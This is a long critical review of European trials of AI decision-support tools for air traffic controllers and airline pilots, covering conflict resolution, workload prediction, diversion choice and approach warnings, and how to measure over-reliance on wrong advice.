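In a March 2025 trial for the JARVIS project, ENAC and Airbus Defence and Space compared three versions of a conflict tool. ENAC (2025) describes a baseline that only detected conflicts, a second version that added advice from a model trained on real controllers' decisions, and a third that added advice based on expert judgement. This design is particularly useful because comparing the last two versions shows whether learning from data adds anything to rules that experts could write down. Many AI trials leave out that comparison, so a benefit of having any advice can be mistaken for a benefit of machine learning.

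However, the baseline may have included more than conflict detection. In a later post, ENAC (2025) wrote that the existing Airbus tool already proposes conflict-free paths and that the new component, CORA, ranks them by controllers' preferences. If controllers could see the unranked paths in the baseline, the trial measured the effect of ranking them, and any benefit would probably be smaller than that of adding advice to conflict detection alone.

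Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that eight controllers took part, all with more than ten years' experience. Each worked for three days, with automated pilots and neighbouring sectors. ENAC first called the 3–7 March session a validation session and later called it a dry run. It had planned for three more controllers to take part in the second session. If the eight include everyone from both sessions, only three of them may have taken part in the session that ENAC counts as the first real validation. ENAC also planned another session for May.

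SESAR said in spring 2025 that it was too early to share outcomes, and ENAC promised results by the end of the year. CORDIS now lists a final validation report for each of JARVIS's three tools, including its cockpit assistant. None of the announcements shows whether controllers did better with learned advice than with expert rules. Controllers may well have accepted the learned advice more often, since the model was trained to reflect their preferences, but the tool would also need to help them solve conflicts earlier or more safely.

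In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, a paper from the ARTIMATION project on explaining AI advice, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three ways of presenting solutions from a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best, and mixes and alters them over many rounds. It favoured solutions with short conflicts or none, short paths and few instructions.

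The simplest display, the "black box", showed only the proposed paths and the instructions to give. A heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely fly and red areas where they would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last possible moment to act. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew the solution they would choose and answered questions. There was no condition without advice.

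The 21 participants were either experts (mostly instructors) or students about to start work at control centres. The article gives the split as 10 experts and 11 students in one place and the reverse in another, but 11 experts took part in the debriefings. All 11 preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students also chose it, three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard.

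The questionnaire results mostly matched these preferences. Across the whole group, participants understood the black box better than the storyboard (p = 0.030) and found it more acceptable than either alternative. Students trusted the advice more than experts did (p = 0.009). But experts' brain signals indicated a weak preference for the storyboard (p = 0.088). Hurter and colleagues suggest that the signals captured an instinctive reaction and the questionnaires a considered judgement about work, but a result this weak could also be due to chance.

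The researchers conclude that explanations are not always necessary. That seems right for urgent conflicts, but the trial compared whole displays, and the more detailed ones were also more cluttered and less familiar. Some participants said the heat map hid important information on the radar. A short, well-placed explanation might have done better. The experts also said they had too little training to trust any version. Participants saw more use for the detailed displays in training, where there is time to study them.

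Some participants, especially students, said they doubted their own plan when the advice differed from it. This doubt could help if the plan is bad, but if the plan is good, the controller loses time and may fall behind the traffic. Hurter and colleagues analysed questionnaires, brain signals and debriefings, so their results do not show whether the doubt helped or hindered more often.

The AWARE project took a different approach to explanation, basing its conflict tool on fixed calculations designed to follow controllers' reasoning. A separate AI assistant supplies the tool's data. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool looks 15 minutes ahead and checks every proposed manoeuvre three times, assuming that the aircraft starts it immediately, after 15 seconds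 or after 30 seconds. The tool accepts a manoeuvre as conflict-free only if it finds no conflict in any of the three cases.

This is a good precaution, but 30 seconds may be too short. Kallinen and colleagues estimate that a controller can take up to about 40 seconds just to notice a problem and get a message to the crew. The tool also solves conflicts one pair at a time, even when one aircraft is in several. In ARTIMATION, most participants saw little use for advice on two-aircraft conflicts and wanted help with those involving three or more.

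AWARE's assistant has two modes. In advisory mode, the controller makes every decision. In execution mode, the assistant notifies the controller of a planned action and carries it out after a set time, initially 30 seconds. Pérez-Castán and colleagues also write that the controller must accept or reject each manoeuvre, so it is unclear what happens if a busy controller does neither. Under the first description, the assistant goes ahead if the controller doesn't respond, so a trial should record whether the controller had looked at the aircraft before the time ran out.

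The University of Zagreb, which coordinates the AWARE project, says the team ran human-in-the-loop simulations and presented them at an open day in Iceland, but it gave no figures. AWARE's predecessor, AISA, compared an AI system's picture of the traffic with that of controllers at the Swiss provider Skyguide. SESAR JU reports that the two were comparable, but that much work remained to integrate them. A system whose picture matches the controller's can still be unhelpful, because it may tell the controller things they already know.

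### Preventing overload

CODA is designed to anticipate when a controller will be overloaded. It predicts the traffic, the resulting tasks and the controller's mental state, including workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. If it predicts a problem, it proposes handing some flights to an AI assistant. With low autonomy, the controller has to approve each transfer, while with high autonomy, CODA makes the transfer and the controller can take the flight back.

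Four controllers tested CODA in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes three traffic patterns: a steady build-up, a decline after a busy period, and a rise to two sharp peaks. All three involved CODA, and Bonelli describes no equivalent runs without it.

Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts during peak traffic. Mental workload did not change significantly, which is disappointing for a system meant to prevent workload peaks. Bonelli attributes this partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to the work of monitoring the AI's flights. The trial also found no measurable effect on cost efficiency or the number of flights handled, although Bonelli still expects CODA to increase capacity.

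CODA (2025) had announced in July 2025 that workload improved in its validation work. The announcement covered a workshop and a smaller simulation as well as the final trial, which may explain the discrepancy. With four participants, a within-participants comparison has 80% power only for effects of about two standard deviations or more, so neither the null result nor the positive ones are reliable.

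A larger trial would still have the monitoring problem, because controllers save little effort if they keep checking the flights they have handed over. Later trials should therefore report both workload and how closely controllers watched those flights.

CODA's team also combined mental-state measurements, questionnaires and system logs into an index of how well people and AI work together. Bonelli calls it a strong indicator of that collaboration. But an index rises whenever its components do, so its validity needs a separate test, such as whether it predicts which controllers will miss a conflict. CODA's forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but its forecasts of stress and vigilance were less accurate.

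ASTRA aims to prevent overload by changing the traffic before it reaches the controller. It predicts flight paths up to an hour ahead, groups flights that will interact and flags areas that will be complex to control. A second model, which learns by trial and error, suggests changes to the level, speed or route of particular aircraft. CORDIS's *AI-enabled tactical FMP hotspot prediction and resolution* explains that a flow manager can simulate a suggestion before using it.

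Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, tested ASTRA in real-time simulations with flow managers, controllers and supervisors. They report that ASTRA's solutions reduced controllers' workload, increased capacity and safety and, in most cases, lowered fuel burn, which are the most favourable results of any of these trials. But the summary of their results gives only the direction of these effects, not their size. It would fit either a small drop in workload ratings or a large fall in late conflict resolutions, and these would have very different implications for safety.

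The participants liked the concept and the display but asked for better integration, better coordination and more realistic scenarios. Realism matters especially for a tool that forecasts an hour ahead. Some of the flights it must predict may still be on the ground, and others will deviate because of weather or because a controller turns them to avoid a conflict. If simulated flights follow their plans more closely than real ones, the forecasts will seem more accurate than they would be with real traffic.

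Coordination matters because the aircraft is often in someone else's sector when ASTRA suggests a change. The flow manager may need other staff to agree and pass the instruction on, and the forecast gets older while they do. CORDIS lists automating some of this coordination as future work. Researchers should judge the results by controllers' workload and actual conflicts rather than by ASTRA's complexity score, which the second model was trained to reduce.

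### Watching a remote airfield

The TRUSTY project tested APSARA, a tool for tower controllers who supervise an airfield through cameras and microphones. According to CORDIS, the tool combines the video and sound into a single output for the controller. In ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025), 17 experienced controllers managed simulated traffic at Toulouse airport by radio while supervising a small aerodrome at Muret. They had no direct contact with pilots at Muret, where the AI detected events in the video and sound.

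This is a good setting for studying reliance because the controllers are busy with Toulouse. But ENAC stressed that the experiment was about interaction and trust, not controllers' performance, and its announcement gave no results. Even strong evidence that explanations increased trust would not show that controllers noticed more events. To show that, researchers would have to count the events at Muret that controllers missed with and without the AI, including some that the AI failed to detect.

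The same question arises for the remote-tower assistant in HAIKU, the European project that produced the cockpit prototypes described in EUROCONTROL's article. The assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, so a trial would need to include some actions that the controller should veto. Otherwise, controllers who ignored the assistant would get the same score as those who paid attention.

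### Where the results agree

| Trial | Participants | Comparison without AI advice | Separation or conflict results | Other main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR | 7 controllers | Yes, but with two controllers and voice radio | No losses alone, 7 in pairs | Mixed results for workload and fuel |
| ARTIMATION | 21 experts and students | No | None | Experts preferred the simplest display |
| CODA | 4 controllers | None described | Fewer conflicts at peak traffic | No significant change in workload |
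| ASTRA | Flow managers, controllers and supervisors | Implied but not described | Safety improved, size not given | Lower workload, higher capacity |
| JARVIS | 8 controllers | Yes, with the existing conflict tool | None announced | None announced |

The clearest pattern is that tools seem to help most when traffic is heavy or complicated. In DLR's trial, single controllers made slightly fewer exit-level errors than pairs in busy traffic but more in light traffic. CODA's reduction in conflicts came at peak traffic, and ARTIMATION's participants wanted advice mainly for complex conflicts. None of this is strong evidence, but there is good reason to expect the pattern, since a controller with spare time can usually find a solution without help.

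Advice is also hardest to check in complex traffic. In ARTIMATION, participants' average rating of how well they understood why the system had proposed a solution fell from 4.3 out of 5 in easy scenarios to 3.4 in hard ones. The averages behind these figures are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that they come from only nine of the 21 participants. If larger trials find the same pattern, controllers will have the most trouble understanding the tool's advice in the traffic where they rely on it most.

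More explanation did not make advice more acceptable in MAHALO or ARTIMATION, the only two trials with published results on the question. MAHALO found no significant effect of explanation on its own, and ARTIMATION's experts preferred the display without explanation. Neither trial tested whether an explanation helped people catch a mistake.

The findings on workload are less consistent. ASTRA's team reports a reduction and CODA's team reports no significant change, while DLR's measures gave conflicting results. The tools change the job in different ways, so there is no reason to expect the same effect from each. ASTRA removes complicated traffic before it arrives, CODA replaces some controlling with monitoring, and DLR's system gives one person both controllers' tasks but removes most of the talking.

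Experience may also affect how controllers judge the AI's advice. ARTIMATION's experts tended to compare the AI's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better, while students treated the two as equal. JARVIS recruited only controllers with more than ten years' experience, so its results may not apply to new controllers, who would also use such a tool and could be more likely to accept bad advice.

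### How much weight the results can bear

The five trials with published head counts (DLR, ARTIMATION, CODA, JARVIS and TRUSTY) involved 57 people in total. Researchers cannot simply combine their results, because each trial tested a different tool and most used different measures. Only DLR published separation counts for both assisted and unassisted runs, and the conditions of those runs differed in too many ways to credit the AI-style tools with the improvement.

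Teams also tend to evaluate their own tools. DLR's researchers built the demonstrator, ran the trial and interpreted the results. This is normal in early research, when few outsiders could operate the system, but it gives teams a lot of room to make choices that favour their tool. DLR's article has "increased safety" in its title, based on a difference that the researchers call not significant. The announcements for JARVIS, TRUSTY, HYPERSOLVER and AWARE describe trials but give no results. If teams publicise good results more readily than bad ones, the published record will make the tools look better than they are. Having an independent group evaluate the tools and report every planned measure would help with both problems.

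Developers can fairly reply that early trials exist to improve a design. Hunger and colleagues describe their trial as a proof of concept whose results need confirmation. They also point to Europe's standard validation method, E-OCVM, under which the safety case for an early concept provides a basis for improving it, and only a mature concept's safety case has to provide evidence that the concept is safe.

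Several of these trials were useful for finding design problems. DLR's trial showed that its highlighting should cover exit levels, ARTIMATION's that its heat map could hide the radar picture, and ASTRA's that coordination needs work. Seven controllers, or even four, are enough to find problems like these. Trials this small are less convincing as evidence that a tool increases safety or capacity.

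DLR planned another trial with more controllers and heavier traffic. Hunger and colleagues list other conditions still to test, including weather, military airspace, neighbouring sectors that also have only one controller, and failure of the support tools. Testing tool failure is especially important for this concept because a single controller whose conflict highlighting stops working has no colleague beside them to notice what they have missed.

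## What trials of pilot tools have found

Cockpit trials yield far less data per person than control-room trials. In MAHALO, 32 controllers completed 576 runs with advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that helps pilots choose a diversion airport. It also had 32 professional participants but collected only 96 decisions, three from each pilot.

Controllers solve conflicts throughout a shift, whereas most flights are quiet for long stretches and an emergency may last only minutes. Researchers can skip most of the quiet phase, as Zhang and colleagues did by starting each flight a couple of minutes before the problem, but pilots then know something is about to go wrong. Pilots also remember how they solved an emergency, so researchers cannot repeat it many times. Researchers can instead test each condition on different pilots, but differences in skill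 then no longer cancel out. With eight pilots in each of two groups, a trial has 80% power only for differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more.

Airline pilots normally make decisions in pairs, so a trial of 14 pilots working this way gives only seven decisions per scenario. Testing each pilot alone doubles that number but removes the colleague who might have noticed a mistake.

Simulators range from desktop set-ups to full-flight simulators, which reproduce the whole cockpit and move with the simulated aircraft. Motion probably matters little when a pilot is comparing airports on a tablet, but it matters more in a trial about landing or recovering from a sudden shock.

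### Choosing where to divert

Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed results on how advice changes pilots' decisions. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320, with the tool on a tablet beside it. Every version of the tool had a table of nearby airports, with the runways, weather, flight time and fuel on arrival for each.

The baseline version had only this table. The second version recommended up to three airports once an emergency began, and highlighted criteria in yellow if an airport barely met them and in red if it missed them. The third showed highlights throughout the flight so pilots could plan ahead, but gave no recommendations. The fourth combined highlights during normal flight with recommendations in an emergency. Eight pilots used each version. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning, but the formula had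 so many criteria that pilots could not easily tell why an airport ranked first.

All the pilots flew the same three scenarios in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, the tool's top recommendation. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and 31 chose Casablanca, which the tool also favoured.

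The third scenario tested whether pilots would notice something the tool left out. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Its formula didn't account for other Hamburg-bound flights diverting to Hanover too. The researchers had told pilots that the tool used only the data in the table. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was already filling up.

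| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers tested only for an increase and compared three versions with the baseline. Adjusting for the three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was 0.92 to 39, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

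The result also depends on how one counts mistakes. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover because they preferred Berlin for reasons other than traffic. The gap shrinks if one counts the pilots who took traffic into account, who were five of eight with the baseline and two of eight with recommendations. That difference could easily be chance. The baseline group still did better, and it is worrying that most pilots with recommendations overlooked traffic, which the four pilots in an earlier focus group had raised unprompted.

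Zhang and colleagues argue that recommendations make pilots reason backwards, starting from the tool's answer and looking for objections to it. Three pilots in the recommendations group, including the two who thought of traffic, ignored the tool's list and worked out their own options, which gives the argument some support. Some participants suggested that the tool withhold its recommendation until the pilot has decided. One compared this to a captain who avoids stating a preference first so that the first officer will speak freely. Earlier experiments, mostly with lay people, found that such delays reduce over-reliance but that users dislike them.

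The AI versions saved time mainly when pilots had several options to compare. After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds sooner on average with recommendations than with the baseline (p = 0.066), 99 seconds sooner with continuous highlights, and 119 seconds sooner with both. In the medical emergency, most pilots checked only the nearest airport, and recommendations alone did not save a statistically significant amount of time. Pilots with both features decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073), probably because many had already picked Casablanca in case of an emergency and the tool confirmed their plan. In the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ significantly.

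These times exclude the planning pilots had done earlier with the highlights, because timing started when they opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode. Pilots often have time for this planning during cruise, but their plans may not fit the emergency that follows. Before the Hamburg closure, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing and had to start again.

The highlights were meant to explain the tool's judgement, but in the Hamburg scenario they also misled pilots. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, with "medium to good" braking, and the tool marked this in red. Baseline pilots dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the highlights also thought it unimportant but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red was why he had looked at Hanover. An explanation can therefore make advice worse if it draws attention to a minor problem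 when the table omits a serious one.

Seventeen pilots asked what the tool's figures included, such as whether the fuel on arrival counted the final reserve, while only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations* reports similarly that pilots in LOKI, a project at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), wanted to know a system's limitations as well as its reasons. A short statement that the tool ignores traffic might have helped in the Hamburg scenario, though the trial did not test one.

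The baseline was also better than what pilots have now. Today they collect this information from several sources, and 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's greatest benefit was having the information in one place. The trial had no group using current equipment, so it could not measure that benefit. A well-designed table without AI might provide most of the improvement.

Other trials of diversion tools provide less evidence about decisions. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, put seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator with an app that ranks airports. Shortly after take-off the flaps stuck, which increased fuel use and landing distance, and bad weather affected several airports. The 12 pilots who completed the NASA-TLX rated their workload at an average of 7.41 out of 100. The researchers conclude that the app lowers workload, but no crew flew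 the scenario without it. The problem was not urgent, so workload may have been low because the scenario was easy.

*Mayday, Mayday!* (Troyer, Hagl and Jakobi, 2025) compared flights with and without advice from DLR's Intelligent Pilot Assistance System (IPAS). Eight pilots, in crews of two, dealt with an engine failure and a fuel leak in a simple fixed simulator, first without IPAS and then with it, in flights of about 13 minutes each. Heart-rate variability while the crews chose an airport was almost identical with and without IPAS (p = 0.89). Flights with IPAS seem to have been shorter, but the crews had already solved both emergencies once, so the trial can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of practice. Varying the order between crews would not have fully solved this, because each crew would still have faced the same emergencies twice. Troyer and colleagues recommend using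 different pilots for each condition.

HAIKU's diversion assistant is meant to rank airports and negotiate with the crew. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* proposes that the crew and the assistant communicate through "intentions". According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the HAIKU project had finished a first round of tests on all six of its prototypes by February 2024, but that summary gives no figures on whether crews made better or faster decisions.

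### What counts as a good diversion

In DLR's scenario, an A320's flaps have stuck and the crew has to choose between three airports. DLR's app compares airports on distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and stop margin (the runway left once the aircraft has stopped), and gives these criteria equal weight unless the pilot changes this. It uses a method called TOPSIS, which measures how close each airport is to an imaginary best option and how far it is from an imaginary worst one.

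The simpler example below uses invented figures and replaces distance with flight time. On each criterion, the best airport scores 100, the worst scores 0, and the third gets a proportional score in between.

| Criterion | Airport A | Airport B | Airport C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 15 min (100) | 25 min (60) | 40 min (0) |
| Fuel on arrival | 3.5 tonnes (100) | 2.9 tonnes (60) | 2.0 tonnes (0) |
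| Stop margin | 400 m (0) | 900 m (50) | 1,400 m (100) |
| Crosswind | 20 knots (0) | 11 knots (60) | 5 knots (100) |
| Average score | 50 | 57.5 | 50 |

Airport B ranks first with equal weights, but captains who read the same facts correctly may weight the criteria differently. A captain who fears a second failure might give flight time 70% of the weight and the other criteria 10% each. Airport A then scores 80, B 59 and C 20. Another captain may worry more about the landing and give stop margin and crosswind 40% each, in which case C scores 80, B 56 and A 20.

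Even equal weights favor nearer airports. Flight time and fuel on arrival together get half the weight, and they largely measure the same thing, since a flight to a nearer airport usually arrives with more fuel.

An average can also hide a weakness that should rule an option out. In another DLR scenario, a jammed rudder limits the crosswind for landing to 15 knots. That would rule out airport A, but its average would still equal C's. Zhang and colleagues' formula reduces this problem by penalising a missed criterion more than it rewards exceeding one.

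Some disagreement comes from factors the score leaves out. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed 14 pilots a related DLR tool by video call. Thirteen said its filter for airline airports did not cover what airlines need, and the pilots suggested adding criteria such as maintenance, medical care and ground handling for the aircraft type. If maintenance became a fifth criterion of equal weight in the example, and only C offered it, C would rise to first place with 60, ahead of B with 46 and A with 40. DLR's Hawkeye app considers up to 15 factors for each airport, which should reduce omissions but also gives experts more weights to disagree about.

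If researchers score crews with the tool's own formula, every crew that follows the tool gets a perfect score. They need an independent standard, but a small panel of experts may not provide one. In the heart-attack scenario, the focus group preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife because they wanted to stay in Europe. By that standard, 31 of the 32 pilots in the main trial chose wrongly. The tool was not the reason, since seven of the eight baseline pilots also picked Casablanca.

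Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer and the passenger's condition was urgent. Some who had flown in the region thought their colleagues' reluctance to land in Africa was unwarranted. The focus group had discussed only an outline of the scenario, and all four members worked for the same airline. Experts may also act differently under time pressure than they say they would in a discussion.

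*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* models pilots' choices using answers from an online survey. The researchers artificially expanded these answers into 7,140 labelled scenarios, which added no new opinions. A model of this kind could grade a crew's decisions quickly, but it would measure how closely they matched the preferences of the surveyed pilots.

A safer approach is to agree before the trial on which airports are unacceptable and which facts a crew must consider. With stuck flaps, a panel might accept all three airports in the example but mark down a crew that forgot the longer landing distance. With a jammed rudder, it would fail any crew that chose A. Crews could then disagree about the best airport without being marked wrong, but dangerous choices would still count as errors. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in the Hamburg scenario by recording pilots' reasons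 as well as their choices. The graders should not know which crews had the tool.

### Warnings during an approach

SafeTeam tested a tool for a decision that crews have much less time to make. An approach is stable if the aircraft is at the right speed, on the right path and ready to land by a set height, which in this trial was 1,000 feet above the airfield. Otherwise the crew should go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-machine collaboration in destabilized approaches* (2025) cites a Flight Safety Foundation review of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach or landing from 1984 to 1997, which found that an unstable approach had helped to cause 66% of them.

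SafeTeam's assistant uses a prediction model to warn pilots 4 nautical miles from the runway if the approach is likely to be unstable. Five pilots from three airlines tested it in a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich. Each pilot was due to fly three approaches with the assistant and three similar ones without it. Some approaches included a tailwind, a shortcut or an instruction from air traffic control to keep up speed.

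Eight of the 24 approaches the team analysed were unstable, seven of them because the aircraft was too fast. The model missed seven of the eight unstable approaches, and one of its two warnings was for a stable approach. Only one of the eight unstable approaches ended in a go-around. The consortium says that the results support the assistant's safety benefit, "especially regarding go-around compliance". A single go-around cannot show whether the assistant made pilots more likely to break off a bad approach, so this claim depends mainly on what pilots said in interviews.

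Despite these misses, pilots rated their situation awareness higher with the assistant (9.56 out of 11) than without it (8.19; p = 0.013), though the analysis included only four pilots. The model produced just two warnings, so pilots got no early warning on most flights with the assistant active. They may have felt better informed because they assumed the assistant was monitoring the approach and would alert them to any problem. Such confidence would be dangerous in a tool that misses most unstable approaches. A factual test, such as asking pilots for their speed and predicted height at a random moment, would have been more useful than their ratings.

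The project also compared the pilots' own judgement of each approach with the model's output, treating agreement as an early sign of trust. The correlation was weak and not significant (r = 0.26, p = 0.098). Stronger agreement would not have been a favourable result, because the model was so inaccurate.

The interviews produced clearer lessons for the design. Pilots said the warning came too late and didn't identify the problem. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers the mile between the warning and the 1,000-foot point in 24 seconds. One pilot estimated that working out which value was off would take three of those seconds. He or she thought a false warning would be worst, because something else could drift out of limits while the pilot searched for a fault that wasn't there. Another wanted the warning at 6 miles, which would give about 72 seconds at the same speed. Both wanted the assistant to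 name the problem, such as excess speed. A word or two would be enough for the pilot to know what to do next, unlike the detailed explanations that controllers found distracting in ARTIMATION.

### Support for a single pilot

Several European projects are developing assistants for cockpits with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone in the cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot would be on board.

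In one of the larger trials, DLR (2025) tested AIR-DA, the JARVIS project's cockpit assistant, with 21 commercial pilots in a cockpit simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the assistant. During taxi and take-off, it followed the pilot's radio conversation with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. It supported situation awareness and decisions during cruise, then helped the pilot prepare for arrival and landing.

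Each pilot faced three situations, once with AIR-DA and once without. The researchers tracked where pilots looked and recorded their strategic decisions, workload and situation awareness. Afterwards they asked the pilots what they thought of the tool and how much they trusted it. With 21 pilots each tested in both conditions, a simple comparison has 80% power to detect effects of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is better than most trials of pilot tools. But a pilot who faces the same situation a second time may already know what to do. If half the pilots started with AIR-DA, the researchers could check for this by comparing only first attempts, although that would leave ten or eleven pilots in each group.

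Neither DLR's announcement nor CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* gives any results. DLR was still analysing the data in November 2025, and JARVIS has since produced a final validation report on the tool. The eye-tracking data could be particularly informative, because pilots who decide faster with AIR-DA but look at the weather or fuel less often may be accepting its advice without checking.

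Comparing one pilot's performance with and without AIR-DA will not show whether it can replace a second pilot, because a pilot may do better with the assistant and still do worse than a crew of two. To support reducing the crew, a trial would need to use two pilots with today's equipment as its baseline, and it should test for non-inferiority with a strict margin.

HAIKU's other cockpit prototype is for a single pilot who has just been startled. *FOCUS* describes how it slowly brightens and dims the cockpit lights to pace the pilot's breathing, and draws attention to information the pilot may have missed. Five pilots tried it in two startling scenarios in an A320 simulator and welcomed it as a useful addition. Their approval is encouraging for an early design, but it doesn't show whether they recovered sooner. A later trial could measure the time to each pilot's first correct action, though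 each pilot could provide only one or two good measurements because people who have just been startled will expect it to happen again.

DLR has tested other forms of support for small crews. Fourteen airline pilots tried a Virtual Co-Pilot and a Remote Co-Pilot, and DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) reports "great potential" for reducing workload. In another study, DLR (2025) tested a display that divides pending tasks between the pilot and the assistant, and concluded from initial results that it can support a pilot flying alone. These results are reasonable grounds for further work, but without a published comparison with a normal crew, they are weak evidence of a benefit.

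At least one assistant has also been tested in flight. In the DARWIN project, Honeywell, DLR, the aircraft maker Pipistrel and EUROCONTROL tested a digital co-pilot with simulated emergencies, including on four flights in a four-seat light aircraft, according to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*. Real motion, noise and radio traffic can reveal practical problems that a simulator misses, but four flights cannot show how airline crews would use the system in a real emergency.

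Published results are lacking on assistants that use large language models, for example to find a checklist or answer questions about a flight. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* interprets the EU's AI Act as currently ruling out such models for safety-critical systems, because they can invent plausible but false answers. These assistants would also be harder to test, because two pilots who ask the same question may get different answers. Researchers would have to record and grade every answer to tell whether a mistake came from the pilot or the model.

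### Speed, workload and reliance

| Tool | Pilots | Comparison without the tool's advice | Decisions or actions | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-version diversion tool | 32, alone | Yes, with the same table of airports | Faster in one scenario; more pilots overlooked traffic with recommendations | Not reported |
| IPAS | 8, in pairs | Yes, but always first | Apparently shorter flights, possibly from practice | No significant change in heart-rate variability |
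| DLR's airport-ranking app | 14, in pairs | No | Favourable ratings | Very low, with nothing to compare |
| SafeTeam's approach assistant | 5 | Yes | One go-around in eight unstable approaches | No significant change |
| FOCUS | 5 | None described | Favourable comments | None reported |
| AIR-DA | 21 | Yes | None announced | None announced |

None of the comparisons with published figures found that advice lowered workload. In SafeTeam's trial, workload was slightly higher with the assistant (7.85 out of 20, compared with 6.51 without it), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). One likely reason is that the pilots had little workload to reduce. Troyer's crews gave an average ISA rating of only 2.55 out of 5 across flights with and without IPAS. Future trials should include harder emergencies, in which pilots have to fly the aircraft, talk to air traffic control and choose an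 airport at the same time.

Harder emergencies would also test reliance better. Only Zhang and colleagues measured reliance through pilots' decisions, and their pilots tended to miss the traffic problem in the Hamburg scenario when they had recommendations, even without time pressure. A busier pilot would have more to gain from a quick answer but less time to consider what the tool had left out.

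## Testing what operators do when the advice is wrong

Most advice in a trial is good, so average results mainly reflect how people perform when the tool works. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pieces of advice from a conflict tool is bad, and eight controllers each receive 40 pieces. The trial has a 27% chance of including any bad advice, so the controllers could get excellent scores whether they check every suggestion or none.

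Researchers deliberately make the tool give wrong or late advice, or stay silent when it should warn, and record what the operator does. The operator must be able to catch the failure from other information, such as a third aircraft on the radar in the path of the advised turn, because otherwise catching it would be luck. Operators also miss events without the tool, so researchers need to know how often they miss the same event unaided.

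*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes an experiment in which people with an aid did better on average than people without one, but much worse when the aid failed. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and watched for gauges in the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The eight runs, each about eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid stayed silent at six of them and gave a wrong instruction at another six. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

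| Type of event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with correct instructions from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | About 6 (implied by the totals) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score by 5 points, but students who had it handled fewer than half of its 12 failures correctly. On average, they got about 11 more ordinary events right than students without it, and made about six more errors when the aid failed. The aid therefore did more harm than good if an error during a failure was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on an ordinary event. If the aid had failed at only 1% of events, and people had reacted to each failure in the same way, that threshold would have been about 24 times, although people may check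 a more reliable aid less.

### Four outcomes and four measures

In the invented data below, eight controllers each accept or reject 25 pieces of advice, five of which are wrong.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Wrong advice | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that operators accept, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Under-reliance is the share of right advice they reject, here 16 out of 160, or 10%. The controllers responded appropriately 168 times out of 200, or 84% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

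Two more measures, from signal detection theory, separate how well people tell good advice from bad and how inclined they are to accept advice of any kind. If H is the acceptance rate for right advice and F the rate for wrong advice, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2.

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Here H is 90% and F is 40%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.28 + 0.25 = 1.53 and a bias of −0.51. A sensitivity of zero would mean people accepted right and wrong advice equally often. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting advice.

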